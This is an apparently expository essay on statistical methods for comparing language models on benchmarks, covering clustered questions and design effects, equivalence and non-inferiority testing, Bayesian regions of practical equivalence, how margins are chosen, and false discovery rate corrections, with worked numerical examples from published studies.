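Kotawala points out that, for a single pair, the ratio adds no information to the p-value. The ratio also doesn't distinguish a test that is too short from a gap that is too small to matter. The sixth and seventh models on MMLU-Pro are 0.08 points apart, so by the formula it would take 2.7 million questions to tell which is ahead. Someone choosing between them usually needs to know only whether the true gap could be as large as a point or two, which takes far fewer questions.

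### When questions come in groups

All these numbers assume independent questions. The design effect is the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

Here m is the average number of questions in a group. ICC, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the questions within a group are, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if they are copies of one another. The formula follows from the variance of the total score on m questions, each with variance σ². If the questions are unrelated, that variance is mσ². Correlation adds ICC × σ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and dividing the total variance by mσ² gives the formula.

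Even a tiny correlation within groups has a large effect when the groups are large. MMLU-Pro has about 859 questions per subject. For the fifth and sixth models, the ICC of the paired differences is only 0.0067, but the design effect is 6.7, so the number of questions needed rises from 5,787 to about 39,000. For the fourth and fifth models, the design effect is 31.5, and the number needed rises from about 430 to 13,621. Both pairs become unresolved, which raises the number of unresolved pairs from four to six.

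The correction reduces the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models from about 15 standard errors to 2.6, which is still significant at the 0.05 level. The 1.9-point gap between the fifth and sixth models falls from 4.0 standard errors to 1.6 and is no longer significant.

Fourteen subjects are too few to estimate a design effect precisely. Kotawala resampled the subjects 1,000 times and found five unresolved pairs in 45% of the samples and six in 55%. The choice of groups affects the count more. Splitting each subject in half leaves five pairs unresolved, while grouping the questions by difficulty leaves all nine unresolved. That last result deserves little weight, because Kotawala measured difficulty from the same ten models' results on the same questions, and nobody draws a new test by sampling levels of difficulty.

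A team needs the correction only for claims about subjects that are not on the test. If the claim is about new questions from the same 14 subjects in the same proportions, a model's strength in law is part of what the team is measuring, and treating it as noise would make the interval too wide.

The clustered standard error makes the correction directly from the data, without a separate estimate of the ICC. Miller's version for a paired comparison takes each item's difference minus the average difference, adds up these deviations within each group, and squares the total:

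SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (total deviation in the group)²)

Unrelated deviations within a group partly cancel, so their total stays small, but if a model does unusually well on the whole group, the deviations all have the same sign and the total is large.

The design effect is the square of the ratio of the clustered standard error to the simple one. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. Miller found a ratio of 1.88 for a single model's score on it, so the 2,500 questions carry about as much information as 700 independent ones. On RACE-H, a reading test with three or four questions per passage, the ratio was only 1.10.

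Mandujano Reyes simulated the same comparison with 250 groups of questions. With 8 to 16 questions per group, the clustered standard error was about 1.4 times the simple one when the correlation was moderate and 1.6 times when it was stronger. With up to 24 questions per group and a still stronger correlation, it was 2.1 times the simple one, so about 4,000 questions were equivalent to 900 independent ones.

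These ratios are for one model's scores and may not apply to the difference between two models' scores. A difficult passage lowers both models' scores, and subtracting one from the other cancels much of that effect. The team should therefore calculate the clustered standard error from the paired differences instead of multiplying a paired standard error by a ratio from one model's scores.

### Testing for equivalence

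An equivalence test reverses the usual burden of proof. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the equivalence margin, in either direction, and the researcher has to show that the gap is smaller.

The usual method for testing equivalence is two one-sided tests (TOST). With a margin of one point, the first tests whether the gap is significantly below +1 and the second whether it is significantly above −1. If both p-values are below 0.05, we conclude that the models are equivalent within one point. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −1 and +1. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error on its own side. The true gap can't be beyond both margins at once, so the chance of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%.

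In Kotawala's comparison of Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B on HellaSwag, the difference in accuracy is nominally significant, but the models are also equivalent within one percentage point. Of 10,042 items, only Gemma answered 295 correctly and only Llama answered 249 correctly, so Gemma leads by 0.46 points, with a standard error of 0.23. The chi-squared version of McNemar's test gives p = 0.049. With an equivalence margin of one point, the gap is 2.3 standard errors below the upper limit and 6.3 above the lower limit, so the larger of the two one-sided p-values is 0.01. The 90% interval runs from 0.1 to 0.8 points, so the test would not show equivalence with a margin of half a point.

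The table applies a one-point margin to several of the comparisons above.

| Comparison | Gap (points) | p-value for a difference | 90% interval | Equivalent within one point? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, real or empty draft | 4.5 | 0.095 | 0.6 to 8.5 | Not shown |
| HellaSwag, Gemma and Llama | 0.46 | 0.049 | 0.1 to 0.8 | Yes |
| MMLU-Pro, third and fourth models | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.0 to 0.2 | Yes |
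| MMLU-Pro, sixth and seventh models | 0.08 | 0.87 | −0.7 to 0.8 | Yes |
| The same pair, grouped by subject | 0.08 | 0.96 | −2.4 to 2.6 | Not shown |

The GPQA comparison and the comparison of the third and fourth models on MMLU-Pro both have p-values near 0.1, but the GPQA data are consistent with a gap of 8 points, while the MMLU-Pro data rule out any gap above 0.2 points. The last two rows show that equivalence tests also depend on the independence assumption. If the subjects are a random sample, the data on the sixth and seventh models are consistent with a gap of more than 2 points in either direction.

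Showing equivalence takes slightly more items than detecting a gap of the same size. If two models are truly equal, the number needed for 80% power is

N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × σ²/margin² = 8.56σ²/margin²

The first number comes from the one-sided threshold. The second is 1.28 rather than 0.84 because the observed gap can be too large in either direction, so the 20% chance of failure is split into 10% at each margin. With σ² = 0.1, a one-point margin requires about 8,600 items and a two-point margin about 2,100. If the true gap is half a point, the one-point margin requires about 25,000 items because the gap is closer to the margin.

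Compressed language models save memory, typically by storing their parameters at lower precision, and developers often say that they are practically as good as the originals. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, estimates how many test questions are needed to support that claim. On MMLU, one model is typically right and the other wrong on 14% of the questions, and Singh calculates that showing their accuracies are within two points of each other takes 2,164 questions. On GPQA, a harder test, the share is only about 5%, and the number needed is 749. However, Singh's formula uses 0.84 where it should use 1.28, which gives a power of 60% instead of the stated 80%. The corrected figures are about 3,000 and 1,040.

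Singh also collected 1,707 published comparisons between a compressed model and its original, each on one task. The two models were equivalent within two points in 121 comparisons and significantly different in 390. In the other 1,207, or 71%, neither was established. The counts exceed the total by 11, so 11 comparisons must have been both equivalent and significantly different. Differences that are significant but demonstrably small are rare here, mainly because most of the tests were too short to show that a difference was small.

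Two models with equivalent accuracy can still give different answers. In 145 of the comparisons, the compressed model had the same score as the original, but in 128 of those it got different items right. In the most extreme case, 34 of 198 answers went from right to wrong and another 34 from wrong to right. A team whose customers rely on particular answers should check which items only one of the models got right, as well as the difference in accuracy.

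### The region of practical equivalence

*Time for a Change* (Benavoli, Corani and colleagues, 2016) argues that machine-learning researchers should calculate the probability that one model is better instead of using significance tests. Its Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution, which describes how plausible each possible gap between the models is before the data are considered. Combining the prior with the data gives a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each gap is afterwards.

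The researcher then chooses a region of practical equivalence, such as −1 to +1 point, and calculates how much of the posterior distribution lies inside, above and below it. If more than 95% lies inside the region, the researcher concludes that the models are practically equivalent. If more than 95% lies above it, or more than 95% lies below it, the researcher concludes that one model is better by enough to matter. Otherwise the comparison remains undecided.

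For the HellaSwag pair, a prior that treats all gaps as equally plausible gives a posterior centred on 0.46 points with a standard deviation of 0.23. The probability that Gemma is better at all is about 98%, and the probability that the gap is smaller than one point is 99%, so the two conclusions don't look contradictory.

Benavoli and colleagues compared five classifiers, two at a time, on 54 datasets, which makes 540 comparisons. They used a region of one point either way:

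| Ordinary test | Comparisons | Practically different | Practically equivalent | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant | 199 | 142 | 6 | 51 |
| Not significant | 341 | 0 | 74 | 267 |

About 29% of the significant results therefore didn't establish a practical difference, although only six were clearly negligible. The method also found equivalence in 74 cases where an ordinary test found no significant difference.

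The clearest example is the comparison of J48, a decision-tree program, with a modified version of it on all 54 datasets combined. The modification made a consistent but tiny difference. The difference was significant by the Wilcoxon test, with a p-value that rounds to 0.000, but the Bayesian version of that test gave a probability of 1.000 that practical equivalence was the most likely outcome.

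Most of the benefit in these examples comes from the region, not the Bayesian calculation. Benavoli and colleagues note that, with the prior they use for single datasets, the posterior gives the same numbers as an ordinary t-test. Two one-sided tests on the same data would usually agree with the Bayesian rule, which is slightly stricter because both tails together must contain less than 5%. The Bayesian answer is easier to explain to someone making a decision, and it can include prior knowledge. For example, a prior concentrated on small gaps would shrink the exaggerated results from short tests, while a flat prior would leave them unchanged.

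The 95% threshold can also be derived from the losses assigned to each decision. Benavoli and colleagues give an example in which a wrong conclusion has a loss of 20 and leaving the question undecided has a loss of 1. A conclusion with a 5% chance of being wrong has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 = 1, the same as leaving the question undecided, so it is worth drawing only if its probability exceeds 95%. If the loss from a wrong conclusion were only 10 times the loss from no conclusion, the threshold would be 90%.

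### Two examples from Williams

The result depends on the scale on which the researcher sets the equivalence region. In Williams's Danish–English comparison, the graph network led by 3.9 points (p = 0.045). The network alone was right on 198 of the 1,000 sentence pairs, and the language model alone was right on 159. Williams set the region on the share of these discordant pairs that favoured one model, and counted any share between about 45% and 55% as equivalent. The probability of equivalence was 43% and the probability that the network was better in practice was 57%, so the comparison was undecided.

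A region of one point of accuracy gives a very different answer. With a flat prior and a standard error of 1.9 points, the probability is about 6% that the true gap is between −1 and +1, and about 94% that the network is more than one point better. The 94% is still just short of the 95% threshold, but a team with a 90% threshold would choose the network.

The two regions disagree because a share of discordant items doesn't correspond to a fixed number of points. When 36% of the items are discordant, a share of 55% amounts to a gap of about 3.5 points. When few items are discordant, the same share amounts to almost nothing:

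| Comparison | Discordant items | Williams's region in points of accuracy | Probability of equivalence, Williams's region | Probability of equivalence, one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish–English | 35.7% | ±3.5 | 43% | 6% |
| HellaSwag, Gemma and Llama | 5.4% | ±0.5 | 64% | 99% |
| MMLU-Pro, third and fourth models | 0.4% | ±0.04 | About 16% | Over 99% |

The third and fourth models on MMLU-Pro agree on all but 52 of 12,032 questions. If the region is defined on discordant items, the two models are probably different in practice, even though their accuracy differs by a tenth of a point. Cohen's g has the same weakness. Williams uses such standardized regions as a default for quantities that are hard to interpret, and also suggests one point as a possible region for accuracy. A team can always convert discordant items into points, so it has little reason to use the default here.

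The second example shows that a region of practical equivalence doesn't protect against flawed scores. On the mouse videos, the Bayesian analysis gave a probability of 1.0 that logistic regression's lead over the support vector machine was large enough to matter. After Williams rescaled the outputs to correct the unreliable predicted probabilities, the comparison was undecided.

An undecided result shows only that the original conclusion depended on the scaling, not that the two classifiers are equally good. The raw difference might still matter to a team that uses the outputs as probabilities without correcting them. A team that uses only the predicted labels should compare those, with a margin based on how much harm a wrong label would do.

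### Who sets the margin?

Whoever bears the costs of the decision should set the margin. Suppose a company answers 100,000 customer questions a month, each wrong answer costs $2 to fix, and switching to a new model costs $24,000. A gain of one percentage point in accuracy prevents 1,000 errors and saves $2,000 a month. If the company wants to recover the $24,000 within a year, it should switch only if the new model is at least one point more accurate.

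The margin changes if the new model is cheaper to run. If it saved $4,000 a month in running costs, the company could accept a loss of up to two points, ignoring the cost of switching. The company would then need only one of the two one-sided tests, to rule out a loss of more than two points, because it would welcome a large gain. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test.

Researchers who publish a general comparison don't know their readers' costs, so they tend to base the margin on other criteria. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses a margin of 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because that is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores and partly because it is less than the typical disagreement between human raters. Neither reason shows that 3 points is negligible. Raters' disagreements largely average out over many translations, so a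 difference in average scores can be real and noticeable to users even if it is smaller than the typical disagreement.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points as the threshold for a difference that matters, because the gap between its better and worse groups of models was 30 to 48 points. The size of that gap is a good reason to treat the better models as one group, but it doesn't help someone choosing between two models in that group.

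A margin that suits one purpose can be too wide for another. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in Korean and English, uses a margin of 10 points because that is the tolerance of its difficulty levels. Twelve models did equally well in both languages within that margin. Four of them also showed a significant gap of up to 4.8 points, but the paper describes their scores in the two languages as practically equivalent. That is reasonable for checking that the two versions are about equally hard, but a company choosing a model for Korean customers might well care about a gap of 4.8 points.

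Critics object that any such margin is arbitrary. *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* (2016), which uses a region of one point, accepts that analysts set the limits from experience and that no limits are uniquely correct. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) based its sample size on the smallest effect its authors considered interesting, and admits, "We have no scientific justification for this number."

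The choice of margin can also decide the result. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared five variants of a language-model design by their loss, a measure of prediction error. Five of the ten pairs were equivalent with a margin of 0.02, and all ten were with a margin of 0.03. A researcher who wanted to claim equivalence could look at the data first and then choose the wider margin.

Setting the margin in advance prevents this. *PRISM* (2026), a study of language models that use software tools, reported an equivalence test with a 7-point margin that a reviewer had suggested after the results were known, but labelled the test exploratory. *JudgeSense* (2026), which measures how much rewording a prompt changes the verdicts of models that grade answers, likewise reports that its threshold was set after the first model's results were seen.

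The objection also applies to ordinary significance tests. Testing whether a gap is exactly zero uses a margin of zero, and Benavoli and colleagues argue that no two classifiers are ever exactly equal in accuracy. A margin of zero seems neutral only because researchers are not asked to justify it. If a company needs a gain of one point to recover its costs, a rough estimate of the right margin is better than zero.

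If a paper reports the interval, readers who can tolerate larger or smaller differences don't have to accept the researcher's margin. *Generating Workflow DAGs from Natural Language with Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2026) makes this easier by also giving the smallest margin at which each equivalence test would succeed. The paper set a margin of 5 points in advance and compared several setups on 635 rules. One setup, based on GPT-5.3-chat, was equivalent to GPT-5.2 within that margin. Equivalence to Claude Opus 4.6 held only within 7 points, so the paper claims only near-parity there. The best setup with GPT-4.1 needed a margin of 12 points. The smallest margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, which is 0.84 points for the HellaSwag pair.

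## What does false discovery rate correction change in a broad comparison?

Studies that compare many models on many tasks can easily make hundreds of comparisons, and limiting the chance of even one false positive then requires a very strict significance threshold. With 436 comparisons, Bonferroni requires a p-value of about 0.0001. In *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, Benjamini and Hochberg (1995) proposed a less strict target, the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false positives among the results declared significant. A rate of 5% allows, on average, one false positive in every 20 significant results.

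### Ten p-values

Suppose a team compares each of ten new prompts with the old one, which gives m = 10 p-values. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the team sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position i a threshold of i/m × 0.05. The team then finds the last p-value at or below its threshold and counts that one and all the smaller ones as significant.

| Position | p-value | Holm threshold | Benjamini–Hochberg threshold | Benjamini–Yekutieli threshold |
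|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0050 | 0.005 | 0.0017 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 0.0056 | 0.010 | 0.0034 |
| 3 | 0.012 | 0.0063 | 0.015 | 0.0051 |
| 4 | 0.018 | 0.0071 | 0.020 | 0.0068 |
| 5 | 0.024 | 0.0083 | 0.025 | 0.0085 |
| 6 | 0.035 | 0.0100 | 0.030 | 0.0102 |
| 7 | 0.048 | 0.0125 | 0.035 | 0.0120 |
| 8 | 0.21 | 0.0167 | 0.040 | 0.0137 |
| 9 | 0.44 | 0.0250 | 0.045 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.0500 | 0.050 | 0.0171 |

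Without a correction, seven results are significant at 0.05. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the largest p-value to meet its threshold is 0.024, so five are significant. Holm and Bonferroni each leave two. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, a stricter version of Benjamini–Hochberg that allows for any dependence between the tests, leaves one.

Holm's procedure tests p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Benjamini–Hochberg finds the largest p-value that meets its threshold and counts it and all smaller ones as significant, even if some exceed their own thresholds. If the third p-value were 0.016 instead of 0.012, it would exceed its threshold of 0.015 but still count as significant, because the fourth and fifth meet theirs.

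The thresholds rise for a simple reason. If R comparisons pass, all their p-values are at or below R/m × 0.05. A comparison with no true difference has a probability of R/m × 0.05 of producing a p-value that small. Even if none of the m comparisons had a true difference, only about m × R/m × 0.05 = 0.05R of them would fall below that level by chance, which is 5% of the R results. (R itself depends on the data, which the formal proof has to deal with.)

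### What the 5% refers to

Without correction, a 5% threshold limits the chance of a false positive in each comparison separately. Holm and Bonferroni use the 5% to limit the chance of any false positive in the whole family of comparisons. Benjamini–Hochberg uses it to limit the average share of false positives among the significant results. That average is taken over many repetitions of the study, and the share counts as zero in any repetition with no significant results.

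When the share of false results averages 5% across many lists, the share in any single list can be quite different. In a list of five results, it can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on. If a quarter of such lists had one false result and the rest had none, the average would be 5%. A team that wants to avoid even one false claim therefore gets much weaker protection from Benjamini–Hochberg than from Holm.

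When no comparison has a true difference, every significant result is false, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. Benjamini–Hochberg then reports a significant difference at most 5% of the time. In all other cases, the false discovery rate is no higher than the family-wise error rate, so Holm's procedure limits both.

### Which comparisons belong to the family?

Suppose the same team also compares its prompts with some weak baselines and adds ten easy wins, each with p = 0.0001. The family now has 20 comparisons, and the p-value of 0.035 moves from sixth place to sixteenth. Its threshold rises from 0.030 to 16/20 × 0.05 = 0.040, so the result becomes significant even though its data have not changed. Four easy wins would have been enough to make it significant. If the team instead added ten comparisons with p-values close to 1, the original thresholds would halve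 and only two of the five significant results would remain significant.

Easy wins don't have this effect under Holm, because they pass first and leave the later thresholds unchanged.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee still holds for the family of 20, but it no longer covers the ten comparisons the team cares about. If none of those ten has a true difference, correcting them on their own would produce a false positive at most 5% of the time. With the ten easy wins in the family, the smallest of their p-values only has to be at or below 11/20 × 0.05 = 0.0275, and if the tests are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 24%. The false discovery rate for the whole family is still only 2.5%, because the ten real wins also count as discoveries. But for a reader who looks only at the new prompts, every significant result is a false positive.

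The same applies to any subset someone picks after seeing the results, such as the top ranks of a leaderboard. The guarantee covers the average share of errors in the full list. Those errors tend to be among the close comparisons, which are usually the ones people care about.

*Visible Reasoning Is Not a Universal Optimizer* (Leelar, Chorasiya and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of family can matter. It tested whether asking a model to write out its reasoning improves the code it writes to answer questions about data. Six model setups answered 304 questions in three wordings and two programming languages. For each of the 36 combinations of setup, wording and language, the researchers compared seven prompts with a plain one, for a total of 252 comparisons.

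None of the 252 comparisons is significant when the Benjamini–Hochberg correction covers all of them together, but six are when it covers the seven comparisons within each combination separately. The smallest p-value in a set of seven can pass on its own at 0.007, but in the full set of 252 it must be below 0.0002. Three of the six significant comparisons involve a control prompt containing reasoning-like text with its words scrambled. This prompt raised accuracy by 6.6 to 7.9 points in those comparisons.

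If no prompt had any effect, up to 5% of the 36 small families, or about two, would contain a false positive. Five contained a significant result, so some of the effects may be real, but this analysis can't show which. Leelar and colleagues had made the 252 comparisons their primary family, and they describe the six significant results as localized results, not as discoveries.

A family should contain all the comparisons that could have supported the same claim. If the claim is that one of these prompts helps some model, the family is all 252 comparisons. It may be just one if the claim is that a particular prompt helps the model a team already uses, provided the team chose both before seeing the scores. Kotawala recommends declaring the family before looking at the p-values, and distinguishes claims about neighbours in a ranking from claims about all pairs. The top ten models on MMLU-Pro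 give nine comparisons between neighbours and 45 between all pairs. By Kotawala's formula, detecting the difference between the fifth and sixth models with 80% power takes about 5,800 questions in a single test. A Bonferroni correction raises that to about 9,600 for nine comparisons and 12,400 for 45. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions, which is enough for the nine comparisons but not for the 45.

Some studies correct within small families of tests and then draw a conclusion across them. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) examined whether language models give different advice to users with Chilean names that suggest high or low social status. They found the clearest differences in advice about employment, one of nine subject areas. They applied false discovery rate correction within each comparison of word use, but not jointly across subject areas, models and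 measures, so they ask readers to treat the employment pattern as descriptive.

### How much does the correction remove?

Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *APEX-Accounting*, scored nine models on 160 accounting tasks by the share of an expert checklist each answer met. They compared all 36 pairs of models with paired t-tests, and 34 differences were significant after Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The other two were between models next to each other in the ranking. Muse-Spark-1.1 led GPT-5.6-Sol by 1.2 points (95% interval −2.9 to 5.1), and GLM-5.2 led Grok-4.5 by 1.9 points (−1.6 to 5.4).

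Both intervals include zero, so these two gaps would not have been significant even without the correction, and it changed neither result. When 34 of 36 results pass, the threshold for the largest passing p-value is 34/36 × 0.05 = 0.047, only slightly below the uncorrected 0.05.

This matters most at the top of the ranking. Claude-Fable-5 led Muse-Spark-1.1 by 3.8 points, with an adjusted p-value between 0.01 and 0.05. Two other neighbouring pairs had adjusted p-values in the same range. These were the three weakest of the 34 significant results, so their unadjusted p-values must have been at least 0.0089. None of the three would be significant under a Bonferroni correction, whose threshold for 36 comparisons is 0.0014. A reader who only wants to know which model is best is in effect relying on an uncorrected test.

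The correction had a large effect in another comparison from the same paper. Benchek and colleagues ran eight of the models in two harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step) and compared the results on two measures, making 16 comparisons. Four had intervals that excluded zero, but only one remained significant after correction, a gain of 7.5 points for Grok-4.5. The other three were changes of 2.2 to 3.1 points whose intervals only just excluded zero. With few real differences in the family, Benjamini–Hochberg was almost as strict as Bonferroni.

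Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026) made a much larger set of comparisons in *Saying, Not Knowing*. They tested 27 compressed language models, most at several levels of compression, on 429 rare English words. Each model had to use each word in a sentence and, separately, define it. They compared each compressed file with the least compressed version available. Of the 436 comparisons, 127 were significant before the correction and 95 after it.

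The 32 results that lost significance after the correction had p-values between about 0.011 and 0.05. If none of the 436 comparisons had a true difference, about 17 would fall in that range by chance on average. At least half of the 32 were therefore probably real differences, which the correction removed along with the false ones because it cannot separate the two.

Singh and colleagues' main claim is that heavy compression makes small models worse at defining words than at using them. They tested this separately, applying Holm's procedure to nine comparisons chosen in advance. Eight remained significant after correction, and the ninth was not significant even before it (p = 0.084). This approach suits a large study because the main claim gets stricter error control, which doesn't depend on how many secondary comparisons the researchers make.

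Among these studies, *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (Gong and Wen, 2026) lost the largest share of its significant results after correction. Gong and Wen studied programs that automatically revise prompts. Using 2,095 pairs of successive prompts, they tested whether edits that increased a certain feature, such as the amount of irrelevant information, were associated with a change in accuracy. Twelve features and five types of task gave 60 tests, of which 11 were significant before the correction and two after it.

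Both results that remained significant after correction concern tasks that require following a sequence of steps. Edits that added irrelevant or redundant information were associated with a loss of 6.0 points, and edits that told the model to monitor its own reasoning were associated with a gain of 6.2 points. Edits that made the prompt more motivating were associated with a gain of 6.1 points on the same tasks, but this result did not remain significant because the estimate was less certain.

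| Study | Comparisons | Significant before | Significant after | Threshold for the last result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchek and colleagues, pairs of models | 36 | 34 | 34 | 0.047 |
| Benchek and colleagues, two harnesses | 16 | 4 | 1 | 0.003 |
| Singh and colleagues, compressed models | 436 | 127 | 95 | 0.011 |
| Gong and Wen, features of edits | 60 | 11 | 2 | 0.0017 |

In Kotawala's 40 comparisons between five open models, 11 had too few items to detect the observed gap with 80% power before correction. With a Bonferroni or Holm correction, the number rose to 14. Two of the three additional comparisons had gaps between 2 and 5 points. The third had a gap of more than 5 points and enough items for a single test, but about 27% too few once the significance threshold was divided by 40.

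Kotawala gives no corresponding count for Benjamini–Hochberg, but reports that no gap above 5 points loses significance under it. This is expected when most pairs clearly differ. If 29 of the 40 pairs pass, the threshold is 0.036, and the number of items needed rises by about 10%, compared with 111% under Bonferroni.

### Shared models and shared items

Benjamini and Hochberg proved that their procedure controls the false discovery rate for independent tests, but comparisons that share a model are not independent, and their false positives come in clusters. Even if the average share of false positives stays near 5%, most lists of significant differences may contain none while a few contain many.

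*The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) extended the proof to tests with a certain kind of positive dependence. Comparisons between all pairs of models don't generally meet that condition. If model B scores well by luck, its lead over C is too large and A's lead over B is too small, so the errors in these two gaps go in opposite directions. The 5% limit is therefore not guaranteed for such data, though the procedure may still keep to it.

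To allow for any kind of dependence between tests, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide every threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m, where m is the number of comparisons. This sum is 2.93 for ten comparisons, 4.17 for 36 and 6.66 for 436. In the ten-prompt example, their procedure finds one significant result and Holm's finds two, although Holm's guarantee is stronger and also holds under any dependence. The Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure is useful mainly in large families with many real differences. For the 95th smallest of 436 p-values, its threshold is 0.0016, about 11 times Holm's.

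Shared items cause a different problem if they come in groups. APEX-Accounting has 16 tasks for each of ten invented companies, but the t-tests treat all 160 tasks as independent. If the differences between two models had an intraclass correlation of 0.05 within companies, the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.05 = 1.75, and the standard errors for a claim about new companies should be 32% larger than those in the t-tests. The p-values of the three weakest significant gaps, including Claude-Fable-5's lead, would rise to between about 0.05 and 0.13. Correcting for the number of comparisons cannot fix this, because such corrections work only if each p-value is valid on its own.

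False discovery rate correction can't repair a biased comparison. Gong and Wen tested a second family of 15 associations between added phrases and accuracy, and two remained significant after correction. Instructions such as "make sure to" were associated with a loss of 10.3 points on mathematics. But before adjusting for differences between the prompts, the loss was 27.7 points on one of the two mathematics datasets and 1.9 on the other. Gong and Wen also warn that the optimizer may add such instructions when a prompt is already performing badly. In that case, the instructions would be a result of the poor performance and not its cause, however small the p-value.

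### Small gaps survive

Multiple-comparison corrections filter out differences between models that the data don't support well enough, but a difference too small to matter can still pass because the corrections use only p-values.

The seventh and eighth models on MMLU-Pro are 0.91 points apart. They usually give the same answers, which keeps the standard error small, so with 12,032 questions the gap is about 4.5 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.000006). It stays significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 45 pairs, and would even in a family of several thousand comparisons. This doesn't show whether 0.91 points is enough to justify switching models. The third and fourth models are only 0.10 points apart (p = 0.13), but on a test ten times as long, the same gap would have a p-value of about 0.000002 and would stay significant after all of these corrections.

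Correction can also remove a difference that may matter. Muse-Spark-1.1 lost 3.1 points in the second accounting harness, with an interval from −6.2 to −0.2. The loss was no longer significant after correction, although the data are compatible with a loss that would matter to most users. A team that combines corrected p-values with an equivalence margin can distinguish the two cases. The margin should not depend on the number of comparisons.

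### Demšar's objection

Demšar considers false discovery rates less suitable than family-wise error rates for comparing learning algorithms, because the researcher has to decide what rate of false discoveries is acceptable.

However, the researcher also has to choose an acceptable family-wise error rate, and the usual 5% is only a convention. Stating a tolerable share of false discoveries can even be an advantage, since a team can base it on costs. If checking a promising prompt costs $50 and overlooking a good one costs thousands, a false discovery rate of 20% may be reasonable. In the ten-prompt example, all seven results with p-values below 0.05 would then pass, and on average at most a fifth of the money spent on checking would go to prompts that are no different from the old one.

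A better argument for Demšar's preference comes from the kind of study that *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* deals with. Such studies typically compare a handful of algorithms, and readers take each significant difference as a finding in its own right, not as part of a batch in which a few errors are tolerable. The family-wise error rate fits that use of the results better than the false discovery rate does.

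### Moving the estimates instead of the threshold

All these procedures change which results count as significant, but not the estimates. A stricter threshold can even make the significant estimates more exaggerated. Among Gong and Wen's 60 tests, the estimated effect with the second-smallest p-value had to be at least 3.1 standard errors from zero to remain significant. If the true effect were two standard errors, every estimate that passed would be at least 57% too large.

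Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012), in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons*, propose a different solution. They fit a hierarchical model, which treats the true effects as draws from a common distribution and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. The model then pulls the individual estimates towards each other, which is called shrinkage or partial pooling. In the simplest version,

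shrunken score = average + B × (observed score − average)

B = true variance/(true variance + noise variance)

Suppose a team scores 20 wordings of a prompt on the same 500 questions. After removing the effect of question difficulty, each score has a standard error of 1 point, so the gap between two wordings has a standard error of 1.4 points. The 20 scores average 81%, with a variance of 2. Noise accounts for 1 of that 2, and true differences account for the rest, so B is 1/2 and each score moves halfway to the average. A score of 84% becomes 82.5%, a score of 80% becomes 80.5%, and the gap between them shrinks from 4 points to 2.

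The standard error of the gap also shrinks, but by less, from 1.4 points to 1.0. The 95% interval changes from 1.2–6.8 to roughly 0–4. An observed gap must now exceed 3.9 points for its interval to exclude zero, compared with 2.8 points without correction and 5.2 points under Bonferroni for the 190 pairs. The hierarchical model makes the team more cautious without a separate correction and gives a more realistic estimate of how much the best wording will gain on new questions.

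The amount of shrinkage depends on how much of the variance in scores is noise. The nine scores in APEX-Accounting range from 24.4% to 56.4% and have a variance of 108, of which noise accounts for about 2. B is therefore 0.98, and the gaps shrink by only 2%. Benjamini–Hochberg also changed almost nothing there, but for a different reason. The hierarchical model shrinks the gaps so little because the wide spread is evidence that large gaps are normal among these models.

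Gelman and colleagues also question the usual notion of a false positive because, like Benavoli and colleagues, they doubt that two real effects are ever exactly equal. They are more concerned about claims that get an effect's direction wrong or exaggerate its size, and shrinkage addresses both problems.

The method assumes that, before seeing the data, the researcher has no reason to expect any one effect to differ from the others. That is plausible for 20 wordings by the same team. If 19 candidates are rewordings and one uses a different model, pulling that one towards the rest could hide a real improvement. The spread is hard to estimate from four or five candidates. If all the scores are equally precise, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so someone who must pick one wording would still pick the one with the highest score, but expect less from it.

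### Screening, naming a winner and ruling out harm

Benjamini–Hochberg is usually a good choice for screening many candidates. The aim is a short list for further testing, and a few false entries do little harm if the team retests each one on new items. A hierarchical model is a good alternative when the candidates are similar, especially if the team wants to estimate the size of the gains.

A broad comparison may need to control the family-wise error rate, which is stricter than the false discovery rate, if flagging a result has consequences in itself. In *LLM GerryMandering*, Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) searched for combinations of identities, such as caste and religion, that language models treat differently from what each identity alone would predict. They tested 738 combinations and limited the chance of any false positive to 5%. On average, 3.0% of the combinations, or about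 22 per model, were significant.

Naming a winner calls for family-wise error control, because the claim depends on a few close comparisons and the many easy ones in the family loosen the Benjamini–Hochberg threshold for them. Holm's procedure over all pairs of models works, as does Dunnett's test if the team only wants to compare the candidates with its current model. A Benjamini–Hochberg adjusted p-value between 0.01 and 0.05, like the one for Claude-Fable-5's lead, isn't enough to tell whether the difference would be significant under Holm's procedure.

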